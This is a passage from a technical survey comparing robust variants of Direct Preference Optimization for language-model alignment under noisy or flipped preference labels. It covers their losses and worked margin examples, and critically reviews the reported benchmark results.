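The gains are real, but they do not seem to come from protection against distribution shift. Robustness should reduce performance somewhat on the original distribution, yet the score there keeps rising up to ρ = 1. Emphasizing poorly fitted pairs may simply have helped DPO learn more from this dataset. By contrast, reward models trained the same way improved only slightly on RewardBench, a test of reward models, with their average score rising from 72.3% to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2 and then falling to 46.4% at ρ = 1.

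### Minority preferences and wrong labels

An adversary that reweights comparisons gives more weight to those with a high loss, including mislabelled pairs that the model ranks correctly. Suppose the model has learned a margin of 2 in the correct direction on every pair, and 10% of the labels are reversed. With τ = 1, KLDPO gives the reversed pairs 45% of the total weight. DPO's gradient is already larger on pairs whose labels contradict the model, and KLDPO raises the reversed pairs' share of the total gradient magnitude with respect to the margins from 45% under DPO to 86%.

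Whether this is desirable depends on where the contradicting labels came from. A weight of 45% is about right if they are honest choices by a group that will make up nearly half of the users after deployment, but the right weight is zero if they are errors. The losses are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the loss cannot distinguish them. Protecting against shift requires giving the contradicting labels more weight, while protecting against label noise requires giving them less. Dr. DPO is also derived from DRO, but it reweights in the opposite direction, giving less weight to pairs with high losses.

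In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested KLDPO and the total variation method with corrupted training labels. They used UltraFeedback, which has four ranked answers per prompt, and corrupted the rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores, and top-rank corruption moved a worse answer to first place. The table shows the correlation between Qwen3 8B's ranking and the clean ranking on held-out prompts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

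| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.338 |
| Near-tie, 40% corrupted | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.319 |
| Near-tie, all corrupted | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| Top-rank, 40% corrupted | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.282 |
| Top-rank, all corrupted | 0.039 | −0.016 | −0.056 |

Both methods beat DPO when the errors were small and did worse when the errors were large. This fits the explanation above, since a swapped near-tie has a moderate loss while a bad answer in first place has a high loss. But the evidence is limited, because the smaller Qwen3 0.6B did not show the same pattern.

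Restricting the adversary to reweighting whole groups of annotators or users reduces the influence of isolated errors. Group robust preference optimization, proposed by Ramesh and colleagues in 2024, computes a separate DPO loss for each group and minimizes the weighted sum of these losses under the worst-case weights. A single reversed label cannot attract much weight because its loss is averaged with the rest of its group. The method needs to know which group each comparison belongs to. It can also give a group more weight only because its members disagree with each other. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.33 on a group whose members agree 90% of the time and 0.67 on one whose members agree 60% of the time, so the adversary favours the second group although the model has nothing more to learn about it.

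### An adversary that changes only the labels

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* leaves the prompts and answers alone. Its argument is that developers choose the prompts and generate the answers themselves, so the uncertainty lies mainly in the labels. An adversary that may also reweight prompts and answers can force training to concentrate on cases that will hardly ever occur. The method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label q for each pair and lets the adversary replace it with any p that satisfies

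(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q).

This is a limit on the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance between distributions that here has a simple form. The loss under p is ℓ(z) + (1 − p) z, a straight line in p with slope −z, so the worst p lies at one end of the permitted range. If the model favours y⁺ (z > 0), the adversary lowers p to q − s, where s = √(ρ q(1 − q)). If the model favours y⁻, it raises p to q + s. In both cases the loss becomes

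ℓ(z) + (1 − q) z + s|z|,

except that p must stay between 0 and 1, which limits s when q is close to either end. The first two terms are the DPO loss on the soft label. The worst case adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the margin. cDPO's penalty, εz, always pulls against the recorded label, whereas this one pulls towards zero from both sides.

For q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, s is √0.021, or about 0.145. The fitted preference drops from 0.7 to 0.555, and the best margin drops from 0.85 to 0.22. The best margin is zero when one half lies between q − s and q + s, which happens when q is within ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ)) of one half. At ρ = 0.1, this includes every pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65.

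| Soft label q | Best margin without the adversary | Fitted preference, ρ = 0.1 | Best margin, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.555 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.881 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.959 | 3.14 |

The adversary's optimal choice has a closed form, so DPO-PRO adds almost no computation and minimizes its stated worst case exactly, whereas KLDPO uses a hand-picked τ and WDPO an approximate penalty. But DPO-PRO depends on informative soft labels. The usual dataset has only one yes/no vote per pair, so q is 1, q(1 − q) is 0, and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO.

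*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* suggests smoothing such labels first. At q = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the resulting loss behaves like cDPO with ε = 0.195 when the model's ranking matches the label and ε = 0.005 when it doesn't. The best margin for the pair is then finite, at about 1.42, but a reversed label on a pair the model already ranks correctly with high confidence still produces almost as large a gradient as under DPO.

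In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, with soft labels from the reward model Eurus 7B. To add noise, they replaced each soft label q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q), which has the same effect as flipping a share α of many votes. The table shows how often the model's answer beat the dataset's chosen answer, judged first by a reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini.

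| Method | Reward model: α = 0 / 0.3 / 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini: α = 0 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 28.2 / 21.8% | 43.8 / 36.2 / 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 29.1 / 21.4% | 44.9 / 38.8 / 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 27.8 / 22.0% | 43.2 / 35.2 / 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 27.0 / 24.1% | 40.3 / 33.5 / 28.0% |

In the results of *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO-PRO trails both DPO and Dr. DPO at α = 0.3, under both judges and at every ρ tested. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that DPO-PRO is ahead at every noise level on the reward-model measures. The worked example shows why this can happen. When 30% of the votes for a unanimous preference are flipped, q = 0.7. DPO still learns a margin of 0.85 from this, whereas DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 learns 0.22.

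DPO-PRO has a clear advantage only at α = 0.6, where the noise reverses the majority on every pair. All the soft labels then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so at ρ = 0.1 the best margin is zero everywhere and the reference policy is already optimal. The method succeeds by learning almost nothing from labels that mostly favor the wrong response, which is sensible, but stopping training would achieve the same result.

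A second experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in which staff can phone only a few participants each week. An AI judge compared each pair of reward functions ten times to produce soft labels. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of the final comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With α = 0.3, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Worse labels should not raise DPO-PRO's win rate by 29 percentage points, so the test was probably too variable to rank the methods.

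### A fixed share of flipped labels

The label penalty in Jian and Yang's method, TPO, also works with yes/no labels. It measures distance by a Wasserstein distance in which reversing a label costs 1, so the adversary may flip up to a share ρ of the votes on any pair, including a unanimous one. Flipping raises the loss only when the model agrees with the label, and each unit of flipped probability then adds z. The worst-case loss is

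ℓ(z) + ρ · max(0, z).

For ρ below one half, the TPO loss is lowest at z = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), the same finite target as cDPO with ε = ρ. For larger ρ, the best margin is zero. When the margin is negative, the penalty disappears and the loss is identical to DPO's. TPO therefore keeps the model from becoming overconfident on a single label, but it gives labels that the model contradicts slightly more influence than cDPO does.

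Training against these adversaries does not correct for random label flips. In the earlier example, 90% of people prefer y⁺ and 10% of labels flip, so the recorded share preferring y⁺ is 0.82. With very many labels, the methods fit the following margins.

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| True preference | 2.20 |
| DPO | 1.52 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.13 |
| TPO label penalty, ρ = 0.1 | 1.04 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.84 |
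| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.76 |

Flips have already weakened the recorded preference, and a worst-case loss weakens it further to guard against flips that might still come.

The full version of TPO has two more adversaries. One changes each prompt's embedding in small steps that raise the loss, with a penalty on the size of the change. The other gives more weight to groups with high losses. Jian and Yang tested the combination on texts from the emotion dataset used in the GPT-2 experiment, which they divided into six groups by automatic clustering. When the preferences changed between training and testing, Qwen2.5 0.5B ordered 85.4% of pairs correctly with TPO, 84.0% with WDPO and 82.9% with DPO.

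The label penalty contributed little of this gain. It reached 83.3% alone, while the prompt adversary alone reached 85.0%, even though the test changed the preferences and not the prompts. In the same experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, WDPO had a lower average accuracy than DPO both without shift and under every kind of shift, so its advantage in the original paper may not generalize.

Jian and Yang also deliberately flipped some of the training labels. With random flips, rDPO did best, as expected from its derivation, and TPO was generally better than DPO. When the flips targeted the pairs with the clearest preferences, TPO overtook both rDPO and Dr. DPO at high flip rates.

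### Rankings of several answers

Wu and colleagues apply the same kind of label adversary to rankings. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those that remain. If the adversary may change the ranking with probability ρ, the loss becomes

(1 − ρ) · (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ · (loss on the worst ranking).

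Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking lists the answers from the lowest implicit reward to the highest. The adversary can therefore find it by sorting the answers instead of searching every possible ranking, of which there are 24 for four answers and 3.6 million for ten. With two answers, the worst ranking puts the one with the lower implicit reward first, and the formula becomes ℓ(z) + ρ · max(0, z), which is exactly TPO's label penalty.

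In the corruption tests on Qwen3 8B, the robust version with ρ = 0.05 scored 0.146 when every ranking had the wrong answer on top, compared with 0.103 for the ordinary ranking loss. On clean rankings, the robust version scored 0.347 and the ordinary loss scored 0.362. Doubling ρ to 0.1 lowered the robust version's score on the corrupted rankings to 0.076, below that of the ordinary loss.

The robust loss also helped when the model generated its own answers during training and a reward model ranked them. With four answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the 8B model's output to the dataset's chosen answer 23.8% of the time without the adversary, 24.2% at ρ = 0.02 and 28.9% at ρ = 0.05, so most of the gain depended on the choice of ρ.

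## Discounting suspect comparisons

The methods in this section mostly treat a strong contradiction between the model and a label as evidence that the label is wrong. They reduce the pair's influence, drop the pair, or train on the reversed label. KLDPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to labels that the model contradicts.

### Dr. DPO and the best case

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO). It replaces the average of the DPO losses ℓ_i with

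−β′ log[(1/n) Σ e^(−ℓ_i/β′)],

where β′ is a new coefficient, separate from β. Differentiating this loss shows that pair i has the weight

w_i = e^(−ℓ_i/β′) / [(1/n) Σ e^(−ℓ_j/β′)].

The weights average 1, and a pair with a higher loss gets a lower weight. A very large β′ makes the weights equal, which gives ordinary DPO. A very small β′ leaves only the pairs the model already fits best. Wu and colleagues suggest β′ = 1 as a default.

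Because e^(−ℓ) = σ(z), the loss at β′ = 1 is minus the log of the average σ(z). Dr. DPO then maximizes the average probability that the model assigns to the recorded labels, whereas DPO maximizes the average log-probability. A single label with a predicted probability near zero can lower an average of logs without limit, but it lowers an average of n probabilities by at most 1/n. The model can therefore assign a few labels very low probability with little effect on the loss.

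Wu and colleagues' formula for the reweighting gives the best case, although they describe it as a worst case. They take the maximum of the average log σ(z) over all data distributions within a given KL divergence of the training data. The log-probability is high where the model fits well, so the maximum is reached at the distribution most favourable to the model. The Dr. DPO loss is the KLDPO objective with τ replaced by −β′.

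Their example has two pairs, one with a correct label and a loss of 0.1 and the other with a flipped label and a loss of 1.0. The two methods give the pairs opposite weights.

| Method | Weight on the pair with loss 0.1 | Weight on the pair with loss 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

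Wu and colleagues note that the weights at β′ = 0.1 raise the total log-likelihood from −1.1 to −0.2 and conclude that these weights form a worst-case distribution. But a higher log-likelihood means a better fit, so the example shows the opposite. They make the same mistake in their theorem, where the proof bounds the average log-likelihood from above, which limits how well the model can fit the ideal data but not how badly.

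The best case is still a sensible choice for noisy labels. If the model ranks most pairs correctly, removing the wrong labels would lower its average loss, so Dr. DPO moves toward the clean data. In the example, a loss of 1.0 means that the model gives the recorded label a probability of 37%, and at a β′ as small as 0.1, even this modest disagreement is enough to discard the label.

### No stopping point for the remaining pairs

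Multiplying the weight w_i by DPO's own gradient weight shows how hard Dr. DPO pushes a pair's margin. Up to a factor shared by all pairs, the result is

σ(z)^(1/β′) · σ(−z).

The table gives this quantity relative to a pair at z = 0.

| Margin z | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.99 | 0.23 | 0.027 | 0.0004 |
| −3 | 1.91 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
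| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.053 |

Dr. DPO gives almost no weight to pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts, and at β′ = 1 it gives a pair at z = −5 the same weight as one at z = 5. But the weight is positive at every margin, so a pair with one label has no finite best margin. Relative to its weight at the start of training, a pair that the model already ranks correctly gets more weight under Dr. DPO than under DPO.

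Having many labels per pair does not always restore a stopping point. If a share q of the labels favours y⁺, the best margin for β′ above 1 is

z = [β′/(β′ − 1)] · log(q/(1 − q)),

which is DPO's best margin multiplied by a number greater than 1. At β′ = 1 or below, the best margin is infinite whenever q exceeds one half. In the earlier example, where flips reduce a true preference of 90% to a recorded share of 82%, DPO learns a margin of 1.52 instead of the correct 2.20. Dr. DPO learns 3.03 at β′ = 2 and has no finite target at the default β′ = 1.

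At its default setting of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO cancels the effect of random label flips without knowing their rate. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), flipping a share e of the labels changes the expected average of σ(z) from A to e + (1 − 2e)A. For any e below one half, the same policy maximizes both. With enough labels, Dr. DPO therefore recovers the policy it would have learned from clean labels, but that policy reflects only which answer most people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it as a group, as measured by the size of the majority.

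When each pair has only one label, this protection depends on overlap between comparisons. All pairs start at z = 0 with equal weight. If the model could set each margin separately, training on a flipped label would raise that pair's margin from the first step, and the model's preference would never oppose the label.

### Results for Dr. DPO

Wu and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues with up to 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs on which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. The win rate is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer.

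| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| cDPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO leads in every column, but its win rate was five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none. Random flips cannot add information about what people prefer, and the model's accuracy fell by more than seven points. The rise in win rate could be due to chance. If each win rate came from 300 prompts, the rise would be about 1.2 standard errors, while the 13-point lead over DPO at 40% flips would be about three. Alternatively, the flips may have weakened the training signal and so limited some other damage that training does to the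 answers, in which case the win rate measures more than resistance to wrong labels. The KL divergences that Wu and colleagues report show only that Dr. DPO did not beat DPO by moving further from the reference policy.

The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. Dr. DPO leads DPO by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points with 40%, so most of the advantage does not depend on the added noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead on the original data to errors already in that data. That is plausible for this dataset, but a method that sharpens margins could also gain accuracy for other reasons.

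Later comparisons found smaller gains. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* reported an average evaluation reward for Dr. DPO that was 2% to 5% above DPO's at each of three noise levels. *PLC-DPO* compared methods across 57 combinations of training dataset, model and benchmark, and Dr. DPO beat DPO in 50.3% of comparisons on average. With 30% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO beat a DPO model trained on the same corrupted data 54.3% of the time on one dataset and 51.9% on another.

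### Filtering out the highest losses

ROPO alternates between training the model and removing pairs with high losses. It minimizes the weighted sum Σ w_i ℓ_i over both the policy and the weights, which must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to (1 − ρ)n. *ROPO* proves that the best weights are 0 for the share ρ of pairs with the highest losses and 1 for the rest. Like Dr. DPO, ROPO uses the weighting most favourable to the model, but with a sharp cutoff.

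Flipped labels are hard to tell from correct ones when preferences are weak. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the better answer in each of two pairs, and that 30% of labels flip. The better answer is then recorded as preferred 54% of the time, so a fully trained DPO model gives a correct label a probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%. An error of 4 percentage points in each prediction can make their losses equal. Errors of that size are likely when filtering takes place, because training has not finished.

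ROPO therefore changes the loss as well. Its gradient weight is proportional to

σ(−z) · (1 + α σ(z)), with α of at least 1,

which corresponds to the DPO loss plus α σ(−z). For α above 1, this weight rises and then falls as the model's disagreement with the label grows. It does not fall to zero. At α = 9, a very strongly contradicted pair keeps 36% of the maximum weight.

For a given model, this loss ranks the pairs in the same order as DPO's, because both fall as z rises, so it can improve the filter only by training a different model. With plentiful labels and α = 9, the model in the example would predict 69% instead of 54%, giving correct labels a probability of 69% and flipped ones 31%. The correct label would then remain more probable even if the prediction were off by up to 19 points. The loss makes flipped labels easier to find by exaggerating the true preference of 60%.

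ROPO also makes up for prompts lost in filtering with rejection sampling, which generates new answers and keeps the suitable ones. *ROPO* reports that 40% artificial noise lowered the win rate by no more than 4% in tests with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. But in *PLC-DPO*'s comparison on Nectar, a relatively clean dataset, ROPO beat DPO only 25.9% of the time without added flips and 69.3% with 30% flips. The 69.3% partly reflects how badly DPO did on the corrupted data. Discarding some good pairs would hardly explain the 25.9%, so the exaggerated margins or the use of one fixed configuration for all datasets may also have contributed.

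### Bounding the influence of a pair

Hölder-DPO changes the measure of fit between the model and the data. Fitting preferences by maximum likelihood minimizes a KL divergence from the data to the model, which is very sensitive to contamination. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* replaces it with the Hölder divergence, a family that includes the KL divergence and two robust alternatives. This lets Hölder-DPO meet the standard described earlier for the squared loss, that a flipped pair's influence must fade as the pair becomes more extreme. The method can also use the fitted model to identify mislabelled pairs.

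Winsorizing, a simpler technique from statistics, replaces extreme values with a cutoff instead of deleting them. Its effect on DPO depends on whether the cutoff applies to the loss or to the gradient weight. Capping each pair's loss at 2 removes the gradient from every pair with a margin below −1.85, which effectively deletes the pair while its margin stays there. Capping the gradient weight has a much smaller effect because DPO's weight never exceeds 1. With a cap of 0.5, a pair with a contradicted label keeps the weight it had at the start of training, as under the hinge loss.

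### Trimming against deliberate flips

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who chooses up to K labels to flip. Their defence removes the pairs on which a flip would do the most damage, without trying to guess which labels are wrong.

Reversing a pair's label adds z to its loss and therefore adds the gradient of z to its gradient. In a log-linear policy, the gradient of z is βv, where v is the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers. This vector stays the same throughout training, and its length β‖v‖ does not depend on which answer was preferred. A developer can therefore compute β‖v‖ as a score for every pair before training. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the highest scores, and Soft-Trim-K reduces their weights instead.

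Yang and colleagues bound how far any K flips can move the trained policy from the one DPO would learn on clean data. The bound has one term for the flips that survive trimming and another for the useful pairs that trimming removes. The second term weakens the guarantee. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by n. The closed-form bound for Trim-K adds to this same quantity, so it is never tighter than the bound without trimming. Trimming improves the guarantee only if the deleted pairs would have pulled the model in much the same direction as the rest, which the defender cannot check without clean labels.

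Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies, built on fixed text features, on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels flipped. They then measured the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is ideal for Trim-K, which deletes exactly the flipped pairs. When the attacker instead steered the model towards a chosen policy, the divergence was 0.118 for Trim-K with an added penalty on the size of the weight changes, and 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty.

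### Estimating which labels flipped

Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) estimates a flip rate for each pair and inserts it into the exact likelihood. Its reported gains are the largest among these methods. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, with win rates measured against the model before preference training.

| Method | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, 20% flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
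|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.89 | 64.96 | 62.90 | 56.10 |
| rDPO | 73.96 | 63.99 | 59.75 | 55.90 |
| ROPO | 75.82 | 66.59 | 62.75 | 50.25 |
| FA-DPO | 78.80 | 78.87 | 65.10 | 68.50 |

Doubling the number of wrong labels did not reduce FA-DPO's accuracy because of how Xu and colleagues created the errors. They computed a flip probability for each pair from features such as answer length and perplexity, and flipped every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. These flips follow a fixed rule, so an estimator given similar features can learn to recognize them. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving the estimator only the length features, but the test still favours their method. If flips are independent of every feature, the estimator can learn only their overall rate.

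RE-PO, the expectation-maximization method of Cao and colleagues, estimates each annotator's reliability along with the policy. If the model contradicts a label at z = −2.2, the label has a 92% chance of being correct when its annotator is right 99% of the time, but only a 14% chance when the annotator is right 60% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reliabilities if the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated and each update uses the full data. *PLC-DPO* compared the two methods and found that RE-PO averaged a 49.2% win rate against DPO. This may be partly because datasets labelled by a single AI judge contain no differences between annotators for RE-PO to use.

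PLC-DPO adds a third possibility, that neither answer is clearly better. It assigns each pair three weights that add up to 1, for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie, and mixes three losses accordingly:

q_clean ℓ(z) + q_flip ℓ(−z) + q_tie log(1 + e^|z|).

The tie loss pulls the margin towards zero, whether the margin is positive or negative. If a pair's flip weight exceeds one half, training moves the model towards the opposite label, whereas Dr. DPO at most ignores the pair.

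PLC-DPO computes the weights from the margin after subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. This keeps the method stable as margins grow, but it also makes a label's weights depend on the margins of other pairs. Suppose margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. With equal starting weights and temperature settings of 1, a pair with margin z = 1, one standard deviation below average, gets a flip weight of 0.79, even though the model assigns its label a probability of 73%. In a run with Qwen2.5 7B and only 5% added flips, the average flip weight was 0.265. Some of that may reflect errors already in UltraFeedback, where 22.9% of the original labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores.

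Even so, PLC-DPO has the best average in its own 57-way comparison, in which a reward model judged the answers. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the same data.

| Method | Average win rate | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| rDPO | 55.5% | 36.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| RE-PO | 49.2% | 36.5% |
| ROPO | 46.7% | 12.7% |

PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO varies with the data. It was no better than DPO on the cleaner Nectar and ORPO-mix datasets, where its win rates averaged 50.6% and 50.2%. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, the averages rose to 72.3% and 69.5% on three of the benchmarks. PLC-DPO also beat DPO when Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a second judge on one model, with win rates of 56.75% and 61.25% on two benchmarks.

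An ablation on Qwen2.5 1.5B suggests that reversing labels matters more than discounting them. The full method averaged 59.0% on four benchmarks. Removing the flip state reduced the average to 51.6%, while removing the tie state reduced it to 57.6%. A version that only lowered the weight of uncertain pairs averaged 53.4%. One of the benchmarks, Vicuna, has just 80 prompts, and its results varied by about seven points between training runs, so the small differences are not informative.

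Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) object in *PORT* that all such methods treat an answer as uniformly good or bad, even though a rejected answer can contain correct reasoning and a chosen one can contain an error. PORT therefore weights individual tokens. It compares the probability ranks of the tokens at the same position in the two answers and treats an unusually probable rejected token as a sign of noise. This pairing is crude because tokens at the same position need not correspond to each other.

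### When the model judges its own labels

Except for Trim-K, these methods use the model's current predictions to decide which labels look wrong, so they share the exact likelihood's weakness on correct labels that the model misjudges. Suppose that most comparisons in a dataset favour the more detailed answer, while a few correctly favour a short one. Only those few show when detail is unwelcome, but a model that has learned to prefer detail may contradict them at z = −3. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 then gives them 0.18 times the weight of a pair at z = 0, compared with 1.91 times under DPO.

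The error can reinforce itself, because a discounted pair no longer corrects the model and a reversed one pushes it further in the wrong direction. Filtering out a fixed share of the data can also discard correctly labeled pairs. If ROPO removes 20% of the pairs and only 10% have flipped labels, at least half of the removed pairs are correctly labeled.

The most common safeguard is a warm-up period. Networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorize individual errors, so PLC-DPO starts with ordinary DPO and begins correcting labels later. Xu and colleagues instead fit the flip-rate model early in training, then alternate between updating it and the policy. In their test with 20% flips, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it. For PLC-DPO, removing both the warm-up and the rule that holds back uncertain corrections cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 48.9%,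 slightly below DPO's. But warm-up does little to protect rare, correct exceptions, because networks learn those late too.

PLC-DPO has further safeguards against self-confirmation. It does not let gradients flow through the three weights, so the model cannot lower its loss by reclassifying a pair within the same update. It also corrects labels only in proportion to how clearly one of the three states dominates. With 20% of the labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left this figure unchanged and raised the average win rate on three benchmarks from 71.0% to 73.6%. On unaltered data, the flip weights separated labels that disagreed with the independent reward model from those that agreed with a score of 0.779, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weights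 are therefore informative, but they are still wrong about many pairs. *PLC-DPO* acknowledges that errors shared by the policy and its reference can mislead the method.

Signals from outside the margin, such as annotator identities, could catch some of these errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) proposes another signal and shows that the right weights on the labels can undo the effect of flips exactly. When flips reduce a preference of 90% to a recorded 82%, labels for y⁺ need 1.98 times the weight of labels for y⁻. A small network learns the weights, and the proof assumes a second dataset with clean labels to guide the network.

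Since such labels are rarely available, the practical method uses consistency instead. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then adjusts the weights so that the model's preference between the two answers is the same for both wordings. Qu and colleagues report the clearest gains at medium and high noise rates. But the proof doesn't apply to this version, and a model that is wrong in the same way under every wording passes the consistency test.

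## Setting the noise rate and the strength of robustness

Each of the losses described so far has at least one setting that a developer must choose.

| Loss | Setting | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | ε, or a soft score for each pair | For ε, a smaller target margin |
| rDPO | ε | A harder push on every margin |
| Hinge, squared | β | Less movement from the reference policy at the target |
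| KLDPO | τ | Less extra weight on badly fitted pairs |
| WDPO, total variation, TPO | ρ | A stronger adversary |
| DPO-PRO | ρ and a soft score for each pair | For ρ, a stronger adversary |
| Dr. DPO | β′ | More equal weights, closer to DPO |
| ROPO | ρ | More pairs removed |

In rDPO, ε is the share of labels in the data that were flipped, so a developer's estimate of it can be wrong. The settings τ and β′ and the adversary's ρ have no true value, so developers try several values and compare the resulting models.

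### How noisy preference labels are

The usual estimate of the noise rate, 20% to 40%, comes from seven studies of human and AI annotators that *ROPO* cites. *ROPO* counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones, so this range is not an estimate of ε.

Xu and colleagues distinguish more sharply between uncertain preferences and flipped labels in their work on FA-DPO. In their model, a person first chooses according to a true preference, which may itself be uncertain, and then something external, such as distraction or tampering, reverses the label. Only this reversal counts as a flip. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* instead treats subjectivity, inconsistency and changes of mind as noise, along with the errors of AI judges, and argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove them.

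The difference matters when someone converts a disagreement rate into ε. If two annotators disagree on 30% of pairs and all pairs are alike, labels favour the more popular answer 82% of the time. The flip rate could then be 0, if people's preferences split 82 to 18 and nobody makes mistakes, or 18%, if everyone has the same preference, or anything in between.

The damage from a given flip rate also varies by dataset. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that 10% more noise can cut the win rate by 30%. In their own tests with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 87% to 34% on HH_Golden, a set of dialogues with a large gap between chosen and rejected answers. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell only from 67% to 60%, and it was 64% with 40% of the labels flipped.

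### Why single labels do not reveal the flip rate

If a share p of people prefer y⁺ and labels flip at rate e, the recorded share q satisfies

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

Flips and weak preferences both pull q towards one half, and the data show only their combined effect. A recorded share of 60% could come from any of these combinations:

| True preference p | Flip rate e | Recorded share q | True margin |
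|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Infinite |

With one label per pair, even q is unknown for any particular pair, and a model has to estimate it from similar pairs.

*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the same problem in classification, where many noise rates fit the same noisy labels. For preferences, a uniform flip rate e below one half is possible as long as every pair's recorded share lies between e and 1 − e, so the pairs with the most lopsided shares set an upper limit on e. If some pairs have a recorded share of 95%, e cannot exceed 5%.

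To find the exact noise rate, the paper assumes that the data include prototypes, examples that certainly belong to their class. In preference data, a prototype would be a pair on which everyone would agree, so any opposing label must be a flip. A developer could add such pairs on purpose, but people probably make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs than on hard ones, so the estimate would be too low for the rest of the data. Xu and colleagues, for example, expect more errors on long answers.

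Another clue is that under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring answer A to C equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. If the true values are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, flipping 10% of the labels changes them to about 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. The first two then add up to about 1.55, and the gap of about 0.14 from the third is evidence of flips if the model is exactly right. Detecting that gap at two standard errors would take more than 3,000 labels on each of the three pairs, and real preferences can deviate from the model by more than that without any flips.

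### What repeated annotation adds

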